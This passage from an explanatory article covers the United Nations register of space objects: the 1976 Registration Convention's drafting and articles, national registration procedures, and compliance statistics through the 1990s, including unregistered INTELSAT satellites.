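# Registration of space objects with the United Nations and how well states have complied

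## What the United Nations register is and the terms it uses

The United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space is a public record of the satellites, probes, crewed spacecraft and other objects that governments have reported sending into Earth orbit or beyond. The UN Secretary-General has kept it since 1962. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) in Vienna does the daily work and is also the secretariat of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where states negotiate space law. At first the register relied entirely on voluntary notices, which the UN General Assembly had requested in resolution 1721 B of December 1961. Since September 1976 a treaty, the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space (the Registration Convention), has required its parties to report what they launch.

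In its early years, the register mainly gave COPUOS some facts to work from. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, it became a way of identifying which state bears responsibility and liability for an object only as space law developed. Entries do not have to name the object's owner, though UNOOSA's director, Aarti Holla-Maini, wrote that registration helps to answer the question "who owns what in space?" in the foreword to UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study that drew on interviews and questionnaires with 46 states and the European Space Agency (ESA). *The need to improve registration practices in the context of space traffic management* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) found that most Chinese entries give the owner or operator simply as "China". Readers often have to look elsewhere to find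 the company behind an object.

Governments and a few intergovernmental organisations supply all the information in the register. UNOOSA can query an entry or notice that one is missing, but it cannot register a satellite for a state that has not done so.

The Convention now binds 78 states, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's list for the *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*. Di Pippo (2016), then UNOOSA's director, counted 63 in *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General*. The United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and France are all parties, and Ecuador and Malaysia joined in 2025. Four intergovernmental organisations, including ESA, have accepted the same obligations. Iran signed in 1975 but never ratified, and Israel is not on the list, though both have their own launch sites.

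### Space objects, launching States and the State of registry

A *space object* is anything launched into Earth orbit or beyond, though the Convention doesn't define it in those words. Article I specifies only that the term includes an object's component parts, its launch vehicle and the parts of that vehicle. Taken literally, this would require states to register every spent rocket stage in orbit, and perhaps every loose part, however small, but governments have not applied it that way. Di Pippo reported that in 2016 India and ESA registered their upper stages (the last section of a rocket, which often ends up in orbit beside the satellite), France and the United States registered upper stages and some mission debris, and Russia registered none of its non-functional objects. Because practice differs so much, most studies of compliance count only *payloads*, meaning satellites and spacecraft.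 UNOOSA does much the same, but calls them "functional objects".

Article I defines a *launching State* as "a State which launches or procures the launching of a space object" or "a State from whose territory or facility a space object is launched". "Procures" means, roughly, that the state arranges or buys the launch, but interviewees from Spanish-speaking countries pointed out to UNOOSA that the Spanish text uses *promueva*, "promotes", which is arguably a looser test.

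An ordinary launch can easily have several launching States. Suppose a Finnish government institute builds a small satellite and buys a ride on an American company's rocket, which takes off from the Mahia Peninsula in New Zealand. Finland is a launching State because it procured the launch, and New Zealand is one because the launch took place from its territory. The United States is one too if a launch by an American company counts as a launch by the United States. Article I leaves that open, but some governments told UNOOSA that under their own laws a launch by their nationals abroad makes them a launching State. The officials UNOOSA interviewed agreed that every state involved in a launch has the status automatically, so none of the three can avoid it on the grounds that the others were also involved.

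Only one launching State may register the satellite. The *State of registry* is the launching State that lists the object on its *national registry*, its own list of space objects, and Article II leaves the launching States to decide among themselves which one that is. Here it would almost certainly be Finland, because Finland meets all the criteria that officials told UNOOSA they consider: who licensed the mission, who owns or paid for the satellite, who is able to supervise the operator, and who has their "hands on the joystick". New Zealand might still note the launch on a supplementary registry, which some states with spaceports keep, or are considering, for objects launched from their territory but registered by another state. If the three governments don't discuss registration, the satellite may be registered twice or not at all.

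### What registration does in law

Most of the legal effect of registration comes from an older and broader agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under its Article VIII, a state that carries an object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object", and over any people aboard, while they are in space or on a celestial body. If the object or pieces of it are found outside that state's borders, the state is entitled to their return. Tăiatu and Hobe's *Registration of Space Objects* compares the arrangement with the registration of ships and aircraft. Registration extends a state's jurisdiction to its ships on the high seas, outside its territory, so its law applies on board, just as it does on a rocket or space station registered there.

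Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, including those of companies and universities. The state must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" for the activities of these operators, which is why many states make them apply for a licence.

Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972, which built on it, make launching States liable for damage. A claimant has to show fault for damage in space, but not for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight.

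Responsibility therefore depends on "national activities" (a term that, as Masson-Zwaan and colleagues point out, lacks a definition), liability on the launch, and jurisdiction on the registry. Finland supervises the Finnish satellite and has all three, though it shares the liability with New Zealand and the United States. The three do not always fall to the same state. One government told UNOOSA that it accepts responsibility for the satellites its companies operate but does not act as State of registry for them, because it was not a launching State.

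A state's liability for a satellite therefore does not depend on whether the satellite is registered. But no state has a clear claim to jurisdiction and control over an unregistered satellite under Article VIII. That should give states a reason to register, and the treaties otherwise put little pressure on them to do so. Hobe notes that the Registration Convention sets no consequences for a state that ignores it.

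### From the operator to a published document

UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) advises "National registration first!" The operator of the Finnish satellite would begin by reporting to the body that keeps the country's registry. That body enters the satellite on the national registry and passes the details on for transmission to the UN. States choose which body does this, and *Registration of Space Objects* (Rodrigues, 2020) lists space agencies, foreign ministries and economy ministries among the possibilities.

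Countries with many launches need some coordination to register them. In the United States, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, the Defense Department reports on national security launches, NASA on civil science and exploration, and the Transportation Department on commercial launches. The State Department combines their reports into one list and sends it to UNOOSA in a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter. Some governments and organisations set themselves deadlines. Russian rules give operators five days after launch to file, and the space agency Roscosmos seven days from receipt to register the object. China allows sixty days between domestic registration and the report to the UN. ESA gives itself one month from launch.

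The state then sends the report through its permanent mission to the United Nations, usually the one in Vienna, which writes to the Secretary-General, and the letter goes to UNOOSA. The only other valid senders are intergovernmental organisations that have accepted the Convention. UNOOSA warns that it does not count direct filings from space agencies, universities or companies as registrations, in its guidance for states on the resources page of the *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. Some operators do not know this. Di Pippo reported invalid filings for 24 objects in 2016, against 2 in 2006.

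Many missions attach a model form, which UNOOSA drew up after the General Assembly recommended better registration practices in resolution 62/101 of 2007. Part A is for the information that the Convention or resolution 1721 B calls for, and Part B is for the further details that resolution 62/101 recommends. Part C is for a *change of supervision*, when responsibility for a satellite already in orbit passes from one state to another, usually after a sale. Part D is for anything else a state wants to add.

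UNOOSA's staff track launches and re-entries daily through orbital data and the press, and they review each submission for technical validity. If something looks wrong, they raise it with the sender. If two states have registered the same object, which Article II does not allow, they notify both. After the review, the UN issues the document in its six official languages, and UNOOSA posts it on its website.

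On 23 February 2026 UNOOSA had 24 submissions in process, including three each from Russia and Germany. The document numbers of the treaty filings ranged from 1228, from Italy, to 1310, from Russia, apart from an addendum to an older Ukrainian document. Counts of satellites missing from the published record may therefore include some that their governments have already reported.

### Two document series and an index

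The published documents fall into two series. Those numbered ST/SG/SER.E contain reports under the Registration Convention. Those numbered A/AC.105/INF contain voluntary notices under resolution 1721 B, which any UN member can submit. Croatia, which is not a party to the Convention, submitted A/AC.105/INF/464, which appears in UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026).

The Secretary-General keeps two registers, one for each series, though UNOOSA usually speaks of a single register. They overlap a little. France moved all its older satellites from the voluntary register to the treaty one in 2004, and in a few cases one state has reported a satellite under the resolution while another has registered it under the treaty. When Di Pippo wrote, no state had told the UN that it saw a legal difference between the two registers.

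Nearly all new registration documents are now filed under the treaty. Between the end of 2016 and February 2026, the numbering of the treaty series rose from 785 to 1310, while the voluntary series rose only from 428 to 464. The number of documents is a poor guide to the number of satellites, however. By June 2024, China had registered 733 objects in only about thirty submissions.

Finding one satellite in so many documents is slow. In 2001 UNOOSA created the Online Index of Objects Launched into Outer Space, a database that users can search by state, name or international designator (a standard code for each launched object). Unlike the register, with which people often confuse it, the index also lists satellites that no state has registered. UNOOSA's staff find these through tracking data, national registries, operators' websites, media reports and blog posts, and mark them in a different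 colour. In June 2024, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, the index held around 16,500 registered objects and around 2,000 unregistered ones.

The index is a natural starting point for measuring *coverage*, the share of launched payloads that states have registered by a given date. UNOOSA put coverage at about 91.5 per cent in September 2025. The index is less useful for rocket stages and debris because it omits them even when a state has registered them. Di Pippo blames this omission for a mistaken belief that the UN refuses such entries. In 2026 UNOOSA listed the index as unavailable because of changes to its website, and gave no date for its return.

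### Tracking catalogues and frequency filings

The most widely used list of objects in orbit is the US military's catalogue, which the 18th Space Defense Squadron publishes at Space-Track.org. The squadron lists every object it is aware of, down to a size of roughly 6 to 10 centimetres, whether or not a government has declared it. Number 1 is the rocket that carried Sputnik to orbit, and number 2 is Sputnik. Much of the catalogue is junk. By Di Pippo's figures, only 23 per cent of the tracked objects in Earth orbit in 2016 were working spacecraft or had once been. The official American registry is a separate list, which the State Department has kept since 1977.

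The catalogue is more useful than the register for avoiding collisions. States give the UN a few basic figures for an orbit (its period, its tilt and its highest and lowest points) and do not update them regularly. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues judge these figures inadequate for precise orbital calculations. But tracking cannot settle which state has jurisdiction over an object, because the squadron assigns satellites to countries as an outsider, while a registration is the country's own acknowledgement. UNOOSA uses the American data, among other sources, to spot satellites that no state has acknowledged.

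Satellite operators also have to deal with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Frequency filings help prevent interference between satellites, but they do not make any state the State of registry. They also tend to come before registration, since some governments told UNOOSA that they want proof of a frequency allocation before they will license a mission, and states report to the UN register after launch. UNOOSA and the ITU have written joint guidance on both duties for developers of small satellites. Some countries handle frequency filings, licences and registration in a single office, while others divide them between departments, and a satellite can reach orbit with its frequencies and licence in order before anyone has written to the Secretary-General.

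## 1961 to 1976: from voluntary notices to a binding convention

Until September 1976, no treaty required states to register their satellites with the United Nations. The register depended on part B of General Assembly resolution 1721, *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961). There the Assembly "calls upon" states launching objects "into orbit or beyond to furnish information promptly" to COPUOS through the Secretary-General, and asks the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of that information. "Calls upon" signals a recommendation, and the Assembly has no power to legislate for its members on such matters.

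Part B set out where states should send information and roughly how soon, but Di Pippo notes that it did not specify the type of information or how to supply it. A government could meet the request with anything from a list of dates to full orbital data, sent after every launch or once a year. The request did not cover rockets that failed before reaching orbit.

The Assembly had told COPUOS to meet by 31 March 1962. On 5 March the American mission submitted a report on 72 objects, with information as of 15 February, and the Acting Secretary-General forwarded it to the committee's chairman the next day. It became the first document in the voluntary series, UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with Paragraph 1 of Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1962). The Soviet Union, then the only other country to have launched satellites, also filed. By the middle of 1974 Canada, France, Italy, Japan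 and the United Kingdom had joined them, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1974). That made only seven reporting states in twelve years, though few other countries had anything to report.

The United States sent its information in batches. UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1964) shows that in March 1964 the United States updated its entries for every American object, although nobody had asked for updates. The resolution asked states to report "promptly", but the American delay grew from 18 days in 1962 to 95 and 78 days in two 1973 letters in the same UNOOSA series. The letter of 5 April 1973 carried information as of 31 December 1972, and the letter of 17 July carried information as of 30 April. Objects launched early in a reporting period would have waited longer. Four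 letters from one country are not a measure of general practice, but the United States was one of the register's two main contributors and was clearly content to report two or three months after a period ended.

The July 1973 letter was number 275 in the voluntary series, which had reached only 464 by early 2026. Well over half of all voluntary notices therefore date from before the treaty.

The convention is the best guide to what the voluntary notices contained, because its drafters largely wrote down what states were already reporting: the launching state, the object's name, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its general purpose. Omissions are harder to identify because the General Assembly had not listed what a notice should include. Before 1976, a state broke no rule by leaving a satellite off the register or by saying almost nothing about its mission.

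### Six years of drafts

Worries about damage did much to create demand for a binding duty to register space objects. A claim under the 1972 Liability Convention is of little use if nobody can tell whose satellite caused the damage. In December 1973, Yugoslavia's delegate told the First Committee of the UN General Assembly that it was "indispensable to know exactly to whom the object that caused the damage belongs". He also wanted states to submit as much data as possible, so that other countries could better understand what the objects were for. He said the matter was more urgent because more countries were joining the "space club".

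France started the process in 1968 with a draft convention on registration, which the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS briefly discussed in 1969. UNOOSA's list of negotiating documents includes a Canadian proposal from that session to refer the technical questions to the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee, and the Legal Subcommittee did so. The most difficult question was how to mark objects with a number or other identifier so that anyone who found wreckage could trace its origin. In 1970 the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee concluded that a marking system able to survive re-entry was not practical at the time, for economic and safety reasons. The Legal Subcommittee then put registration aside until it had finished the liability treaty.

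Real negotiation began in 1972, when Canada submitted its own draft and merged it with the French one. A working group open to all members produced a preamble and nine articles, most of them in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that has not been agreed. Delegations had agreed that states would keep national registries and that the Secretary-General would keep a central one. They still disagreed about what information those registries should hold, mainly because of the question of marking space objects.

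In 1973 the United States and Argentina each submitted a draft, and Canada and France revised theirs. That spring the working group approved ten articles, leaving open only marking and a clause on future review of the treaty. COPUOS settled the text of the review clause that summer. The chairman of the informal talks recorded widely differing views on marking. Some delegations called a compulsory mark an indispensable element of the treaty, while others wanted no article on marking because no affordable or workable system existed or was in sight. One intermediate proposal was for manufacturers to mark the object inside or out, and another was for voluntary marking with a duty to tell the Secretary-General about any marks.

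The chairman's summary does not identify the countries that held these positions, but Mexico stated its own clearly in the December debate. It considered a binding system of "registration and markings" imperative, said the treaty had to be a real advance on the existing rules, and confirmed that it had asked for the draft to be sent back to the lawyers for that reason. In 1974 it joined Argentina, Brazil and Sudan in sponsoring another draft.

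None of the four sponsors was among the seven states that had reported launches. They saw themselves as possible victims of falling debris, and compulsory marking would have placed little burden on them.

In Geneva in May 1974, the Legal Subcommittee agreed that marking space objects would be voluntary, but that a state that marked an object would have to report having done so. In return, the delegations that had wanted compulsory marking got an addition to the review clause requiring any review to consider new technology for identifying space objects. Mr Tuerk, who chaired the working group, presented the result to COPUOS in July and said that "concessions constitute the very essence of consensus". COPUOS removed the preamble's reference to an unfinished treaty on the Moon and sent the text to the General Assembly.

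The negotiators followed existing practice in deciding how much data to require, so states that were already reporting had little to object to. Yugoslavia had wanted "as much data as possible", but the final text requires only five short items. These include the launch date and orbit, which a state can confirm only after launch. The text does not require advance notice of launches.

The UN General Assembly's *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1974) records that the First Committee approved the Convention unanimously in October. The United States, France, Canada, Mexico and Iran were among the sponsors of the resolution containing the Convention. The Soviet Union did not sponsor that resolution, but it did not oppose the text, and it co-sponsored the general resolution on space that the committee adopted at the same meeting. The Assembly adopted the Convention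 without a vote on 12 November 1974, and the U.S. Department of State's *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974) published an American statement commending it. States could sign the Convention from 14 January 1975, and the fifth ratification brought it into force on 15 September 1976.

### National registries and the public register: Articles II and III

The Convention has twelve short articles, and Article II contains the basic duty. When an object goes "into earth orbit or beyond", the launching State must enter the object in a registry that it maintains and tell the Secretary-General that the registry exists. Suborbital flights are therefore exempt.

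If an object has several launching States, they "shall jointly determine" which of them will register it. The article has no default rule for cases in which they disagree or never discuss the matter, such as giving the task to the state that procured the launch or the one whose territory the rocket left. It allows the launching States to make separate agreements on jurisdiction and control, and Tuerk explained that one state's decision to register an object leaves such agreements intact. Two governments could thus agree that one will register a satellite while the other keeps authority over its crew.

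Each state also decides what its national registry contains and how it is run. Article II does not oblige a state to publish its registry. Article III guarantees "full and open access", but only to the UN register. Tuerk thought this access would matter a good deal to scientists. It also prevents a state from registering an object with the UN in confidence. The Convention exempts no class of object, including military satellites, so a government that wants to withhold information can do so only through the wording of its entry or by not filing one.

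Article III requires the Secretary-General to record the information that states furnish but gives him no authority to correct it, even when he knows that an orbit is wrong. When UNOOSA's staff query a submission today, they rely on the sender's goodwill.

### What a state must report, and when: Article IV

Article IV lists five items that the State of registry must send to the Secretary-General for each object.

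| Required item | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Name of the launching State or States | The owner and operator do not have to appear |
| An "appropriate designator" or the registration number | A state may use its own label, which others then have to match to a tracked object |
| Date and territory or location of launch | The name of a country appears to be enough |
| Basic orbital parameters: nodal period, inclination, apogee and perigee | No rule fixes the moment at which the figures must be correct |
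| General function | No rule fixes how general the description may be |

The orbital figures look more exacting than they are. The nodal period is the time between one northward crossing of the equator and the next. Inclination is the angle between the orbit and the equator, and apogee and perigee are the orbit's highest and lowest points. Apogee and perigee together give the average radius of the orbit, *a*, and that very nearly fixes the period, *T*, by Kepler's third law:

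*T* = 2π√(*a*³/μ)

Here μ is a constant that depends on the Earth's mass. Any satellite in a circular orbit at 400 kilometres takes about 92.6 minutes to go round. The four numbers therefore contain only about three independent facts, covering the size, shape and tilt of the orbit. Article IV does not require the other information an observer would need to find the satellite in the sky: which way the orbit is turned around the Earth's axis, where in the orbit the low point lies, and where the satellite was at a stated time.

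The convention also doesn't say which orbit to report. Many communications satellites are released into an elongated orbit and then climb to a circular one about 36,000 kilometres up. A state could comply by reporting the first orbit, even though the satellite would spend nearly all of its working life in the second.

The term "general function" is even vaguer. A state may write "communications" or "scientific research" without naming the users, instruments or experiments. It need not mention a nuclear power source, and the treaty lists no categories. This vagueness suited governments that did not want to explain their satellites, especially military ones.

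The phrase with the widest effect is "as soon as practicable", the only time limit on the report. Before the treaty was adopted, Tuerk told COPUOS that it set no specific time requirement and that the matter was "left to the State of registry to determine". The Convention made reporting a legal duty, but its time limit was looser than the "promptly" of the voluntary system it replaced. "Promptly" refers only to speed, while "as soon as practicable" allows for the reporting state's circumstances, such as a slow ministry, an operator who has not sent in the forms, or a habit of reporting in annual batches.

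The phrase still imposes some limit, because states must perform treaties in good faith. A government that has all the figures on file but waits five years can hardly claim that reporting earlier was impracticable. It is difficult to say whether a delay of several months is a breach, and Tuerk's explanation favours the late state.

National registration is a second source of delay. A state's duty to report under Article IV applies to each object "carried on its registry", so it begins only once the state has made the national entry. Article II sets no deadline in days for that entry, and a state could take a year to make it before the duty to report to the UN began. The phrase "when a space object is launched" in Article II probably implies registration at about the time of launch.

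Reporting later changes is mostly optional. A state "may" send additional information from time to time, so it need not report when a satellite moves to another orbit, stops working or changes owner. The only compulsory update concerns objects that "have been but no longer are in earth orbit". This covers satellites that have burned up in the atmosphere and, on its wording, probes that have left for other planets, but not dead satellites still in orbit. Tuerk hoped this duty would keep the register up to date, but it applies only "to the greatest extent feasible and as soon as practicable". By 2005 the gaps in practice were serious enough for the Legal Subcommittee to take up the subject again. Hedman (2007) describes registration in the preceding years as "rather unsatisfactory". The subcommittee's work led to resolution 62/101.

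### Marking and the search for an owner: Articles V and VI

Article V contains the compromise of May 1974. If an object carries its designator or registration number, the State of registry must say so when it reports the object, and the Secretary-General must record the fact. This requirement doesn't apply to unmarked objects, so the article gives governments a small reason not to mark their satellites, since marking them adds an item to the report.

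The countries that had wanted compulsory marks got more practical help from Article VI. If a party cannot use the UN register to identify an object that has caused damage or may be hazardous, it may ask other parties for help, directly or through the Secretary-General. It must supply what it knows about the time, nature and circumstances of the event. The other parties, "including in particular" those with tracking facilities, must respond "to the greatest extent feasible". According to Tuerk, countries had wanted compulsory marks mainly because they feared that a harmful object could not be identified, and tracking offered another way to identify it.

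The Article VI procedure depends on help from the few countries with good radars. They give it on "equitable and reasonable conditions", which the two sides must negotiate, and a country with tracking data can decide that disclosing it is not feasible. If the object belonged to that country or a close ally, the state seeking help would be asking for evidence from a government with a reason to withhold it. Article VI also allows for the register's failure to identify an object, since it covers cases in which the rest of the Convention "has not enabled" a state to do so.

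### Organisations, amendment, review and withdrawal

Article VII lets an intergovernmental organisation take on the Convention's duties if it declares its acceptance and a majority of its members are parties to both the Registration Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. Members that are parties to the Registration Convention must take steps to bring about this declaration. Only states can take part in the procedures for amending or reviewing the Convention.

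The convention's amendment procedure makes gaps in the text slow to close. Any party may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only after a majority of parties accept it, and it binds only the states that accept it. With 78 parties, a thirty-day reporting deadline would need 40 acceptances, and the other 38 states could continue to report "as soon as practicable" indefinitely. The states most likely to report late would also have the least reason to accept the deadline.

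Article X put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda for 1986, ten years after the Convention entered into force. From 1981, a third of the parties could also request a review conference, which would be held if a majority agreed. A conference would have to consider advances in identifying space objects, a requirement included as a concession that helped to end the dispute over marking. The Convention does not require anyone to act on the findings.

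Under Article XI, a state may withdraw from the convention by giving written notice to the Secretary-General at any time after the convention's first year in force. It does not have to state a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after the Secretary-General receives the notice. The article does not address what happens to objects the state has already registered.

### What the treaty lacks

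The convention's most visible gap is that it sets no deadline, but the lack of verification may matter more. No article gives the UN or another party the right to inspect a satellite before launch, see the national registry, or demand evidence for an entry. In the 1970s a government with radars could compare a reported orbit with its own tracking data and notice an object that nobody had reported. But it could not look inside a satellite to check its "general function", the item it would most have wanted to verify.

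The convention gives the Secretary-General no power to question an entry or to declare that a state has failed to make one. It creates no committee to receive reports on compliance and no regular meeting at which parties must account for their compliance. COPUOS can discuss registration, but it decides by consensus, and its members include the states whose conduct would be under discussion.

The drafters of the Registration Convention seem to have left out a dispute procedure deliberately. Tuerk pointed out that they took several provisions straight from the Liability Convention, including the definitions of launching State and space object and the articles on international organisations, amendment, review and withdrawal. They did not adapt that treaty's claims commission, which can rule on compensation when diplomacy fails, though its decision binds the parties only if they have agreed to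 that. They may have thought that late registration did not justify a tribunal.

The Convention also sets no penalty for failing to register satellites. It does not take away a party's vote in the UN, its radio frequencies or its access to other countries' launch sites. Another party may still protest, because breaking a treaty duty is wrongful under general international law whether or not the treaty says so. But the protesting state would usually struggle to show that the missing entry had harmed it, at least until a satellite collided with something or fell to Earth.

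A stricter treaty might have attracted fewer of the states that mattered. The dispute over marking alone had held up the text for two years, and both superpowers had military satellites that they did not want to discuss. Compared with the voluntary system, the Convention added a legal duty, a fixed minimum of five items of information, and a rule that each object should have a single State of registry. No one could force states to comply, so the Convention's value depended on how far they would do so on their own.

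### Does resolution 1721 B bind states outside the treaty?

Resolution 1721 B remained in place after 1976 for states that had not joined the Convention. Some argue that it has since become customary international law, which binds states without their signature. If so, a country such as Iran would have a legal duty to report its launches even though it never ratified the Convention.

Custom requires a general and consistent practice among states and a belief that the law requires it. The evidence for custom is strongest on practice. The UN General Assembly adopted part B of the resolution without a vote, so no country went on record against it. Both superpowers and the other early users of space filed notices from the 1960s, and the practice of the states most affected carries particular weight in assessing custom. States outside the Convention, such as Croatia, have continued to send notices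 under the resolution.

There is much less evidence that states believed they had a legal duty. The resolution is only a recommendation, and elsewhere in part B it refers to information that governments may supply "on a voluntary basis". Supporters could fairly reply that those words concern a wider exchange about space activities, separate from launch notices. The negotiations are stronger evidence against such a belief. In 1973 Mexico called a binding system imperative, which it would hardly have done if it had thought that one already existed. The Convention's preamble also says that a "mandatory system" would contribute to the "development" of international law, and does not mention confirming an existing rule.

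Registrations since 1976 are weaker evidence than their number suggests that countries outside the convention also have a duty to register. Almost all the large launching countries have become parties, and the treaty is enough to explain why a party registers a satellite. Non-parties are more useful cases, but there are few of them. A notice from a non-party shows that it was willing to report, but unless the country also says it felt obliged to, the notice is equally consistent with a voluntary system.

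The argument for a customary duty is weak on the present evidence, and even if it succeeded, the duty would be slight. Resolution 1721 B did not specify what to report, so custom based on it could require little more than sending some information promptly. It would not automatically include the Convention's five items or its rule of one State of registry per object.

A state that is not a party to the Registration Convention may have a firmer obligation under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, if it has joined that treaty. Article XI commits parties to inform the Secretary-General about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities. On paper, this treaty duty is broader than the Registration Convention's because it covers results. However, it applies only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and it does not mention a register.

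## 1976 to 1996: high counts, and satellites that no state claimed

In 1986 the General Assembly held the review scheduled by Article X and left the Convention's text unchanged. Some governments proposed improvements, but the Assembly instead urged more states and organisations to join. In resolution 41/66 it also asked the Secretary-General to report on how the Convention had worked. His report, A/AC.105/382 of March 1987, contained the first count of compliance.

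Perek (1998), in *The 1976 Registration Convention*, reports that states and organisations registered 1,438 (97.6 per cent) of the 1,474 functional objects they launched between 15 September 1976, when the Convention entered into force, and 31 October 1986. The UN accepted voluntary notices under resolution 1721 B as well as treaty registrations, so the figure measures openness in general, not strictly compliance with the treaty. Nearly all of the 36 unregistered objects belonged to states outside the Convention or to organisations that had not accepted it.

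Perek, a Czech astronomer, presented a second count to a symposium of the International Institute of Space Law in Vienna. He started from the launch lists of COSPAR, the scientific committee whose designators identify each launched object, and looked for every payload in both UN document series up to the end of 1997. He had to judge some cases, such as whether a passing mention of a satellite in a government's letter counted as registration. For November 1986 to December 1996, he counted 1,225 of 1,297 objects as registered, or 94.5 per cent.

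That figure is probably too high. It implies 72 missing objects, but Perek's annex lists 103 for the same period, which would put coverage at about 92 per cent. He doesn't explain the difference. The trend in his figures is clearer than the total:

| Launched | Payloads registered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | 582 of 587 | 99.1% |
| 1981–1985 | 756 of 780 | 96.9% |
| 1986–1990 | 671 of 707 | 94.9% |
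| 1991–1995 | 542 of 593 | 91.4% |
| 1996 | 79 of 98 | not calculated |

Perek called the growing share of unregistered objects "alarming". He calculated no percentage for 1996 because governments might still register some of that year's satellites, and a year or so after launch nobody could tell whether a state was late or would never report. In May 1997, for example, the UN published Luxembourg's notice of six satellites launched between 1988 and 1996. Late reports had also shortened the 1987 list of missing objects from 36 to 32 by the time Perek reprinted it.

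### Two governments and everyone else

Coverage was high mainly because two governments launched most of the satellites and both had been reporting since 1962. *Unregistered Satellites Hall of Shame* (McDowell 1994, updated until 2009) assigns each payload to the state that should have registered it. By its figures, the Soviet Union and the United States account for about 97 per cent of all payloads launched up to the end of 1979. From 1980 until its dissolution, the Soviet Union launched another 1,317, all of which are on the register. Other countries could therefore leave out a large share of their satellites with little effect on overall coverage. States and organisations other than the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia had registered only about 80 per cent of their payloads from 1980 to 2007.

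The 32 objects still missing from the first decade include no Soviet or American satellite. China accounts for 13 and INTELSAT, an international satellite organisation, for seven. The pattern changed in the second decade, when about half of the 103 missing objects in Perek's annex belonged to parties to the Convention, among them the United States, China, Germany and Japan, although Perek wrote that most still belonged to states or organisations outside it and only "a few" to parties. The United States had failed to register 22, including four Space Shuttle flights. McDowell attributes most omissions to administrative oversight. An office that works from its own country's launches will easily miss a satellite launched by another country, and McDowell notes that the United States had failed to register most of the American satellites that flew on Russian and Chinese rockets.

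Some states registered their remaining satellites after McDowell first published his list in December 1994. Canada did so within a year, and Spain and South Korea did so in 1996. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though McDowell doesn't claim that it did.

Perek's annex includes Cerise, a small French satellite that France had not yet registered when a fragment of an Ariane rocket struck it in July 1996. This was the first known collision between two catalogued objects.

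Both counts also left out any satellite that nobody outside the UN knew about. In January 1995 Japan launched a German capsule called EXPRESS, which made several orbits and came down in Ghana. American trackers did not catalogue it and it never received an international designator, so a comparison based on COSPAR's lists could not show that it was missing from the UN register. Such cases are rare, but because of them even a count of 100 per cent would not prove that every satellite had been registered.

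Coverage also doesn't show how long states took to report. Perek found that most reports arrived within several months of launch, the quickest after about one month and the slowest after more than a year. Governments found it easier to report launches in batches, and he thought they followed the principle "as soon as convenient".

### Rocket stages and debris

The UN and Perek both left out rocket stages and debris because most states did not register them. If they had counted everything that Article I defines as a space object, coverage would have been far lower than 97.6 per cent.

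The main launching countries disagreed about how much of this material to register. Until 2005 the United States and France registered all their non-functional objects that appeared in tracking data. France also registered the pieces when one of its rockets broke up in space, according to its reply in the United Nations' *Practice of States and international organizations in registering space objects* (2004). The Soviet Union, and later Russia, registered only payloads.

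Russia defended its registration practice in 2004 by citing the 1987 report, which it read as finding the practice lawful. Di Pippo calls this a "curious statement". UNOOSA, which wrote the report, had observed only that one major launching State registered both functional and non-functional objects while others generally registered only functional ones. The UN has no authority to rule on whether a state's registration practice is lawful.

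The wording of the Convention gives Russia a better argument. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, point out that "launched" may or may not cover pieces that separate or break off later. A rocket stage is harder to exclude, since it reaches orbit whole and Article I expressly mentions the launch vehicle. Jakhu and his colleagues want states to register at least the stages, so that nobody mistakes one for a dormant and possibly hostile satellite. McDowell's notes on difficult cases, *Complications*, also raise the risk that a government could disguise a working satellite as a dead object. If states need not register dead objects, its absence from the register would attract no attention.

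### National registries that came late

Most states were slow to notify the UN of the national registries that Article II requires. Canada sent its notice on 24 August 1976, three weeks before the Convention entered into force. But by January 1997, when the Convention had about 39 parties, the UN had issued only 13 documents in the series for such notices.

China, which was already launching satellites when the Convention opened for signature, set up its registry in 2001 and notified the UN in 2005. Britain began referring to its registry in letters to the UN in 1985 but sent the formal notice only in 2015. Austria reported its first satellite in May 2013, created a registry in August 2015 and notified the UN of it in January 2017. Jakhu and colleagues estimate that about half of the states that have notified the UN of a registry had begun reporting satellites at least four years earlier.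 By early 2017, 45 parties had reported satellites, but only 33 had notified the UN of a registry.

These delays did not necessarily keep satellites off the UN register, because UNOOSA accepts a state's report whether or not the state has told the UN about a national registry. But they suggest that many governments had no settled procedure for reporting satellites, and that registration depended on an official remembering to do it. Until a state sent its notice, other countries also did not know which office to ask about a missing entry.

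### INTELSAT and INMARSAT

The largest group of unclaimed satellites belonged to two international organisations. INTELSAT, based in Washington, ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. An American company, COMSAT, handled its early operations, and the United States registered all of INTELSAT's satellites until 1981. INTELSAT had never accepted the Convention and kept no registry of its own. Jakhu and colleagues count 28 of its satellites, launched from 1981 to 1998, that no state has registered. The United States launched 15 of them, and the other 13 went up on Ariane rockets from French Guiana. Most had stopped working by 2018, but all were still in orbit.

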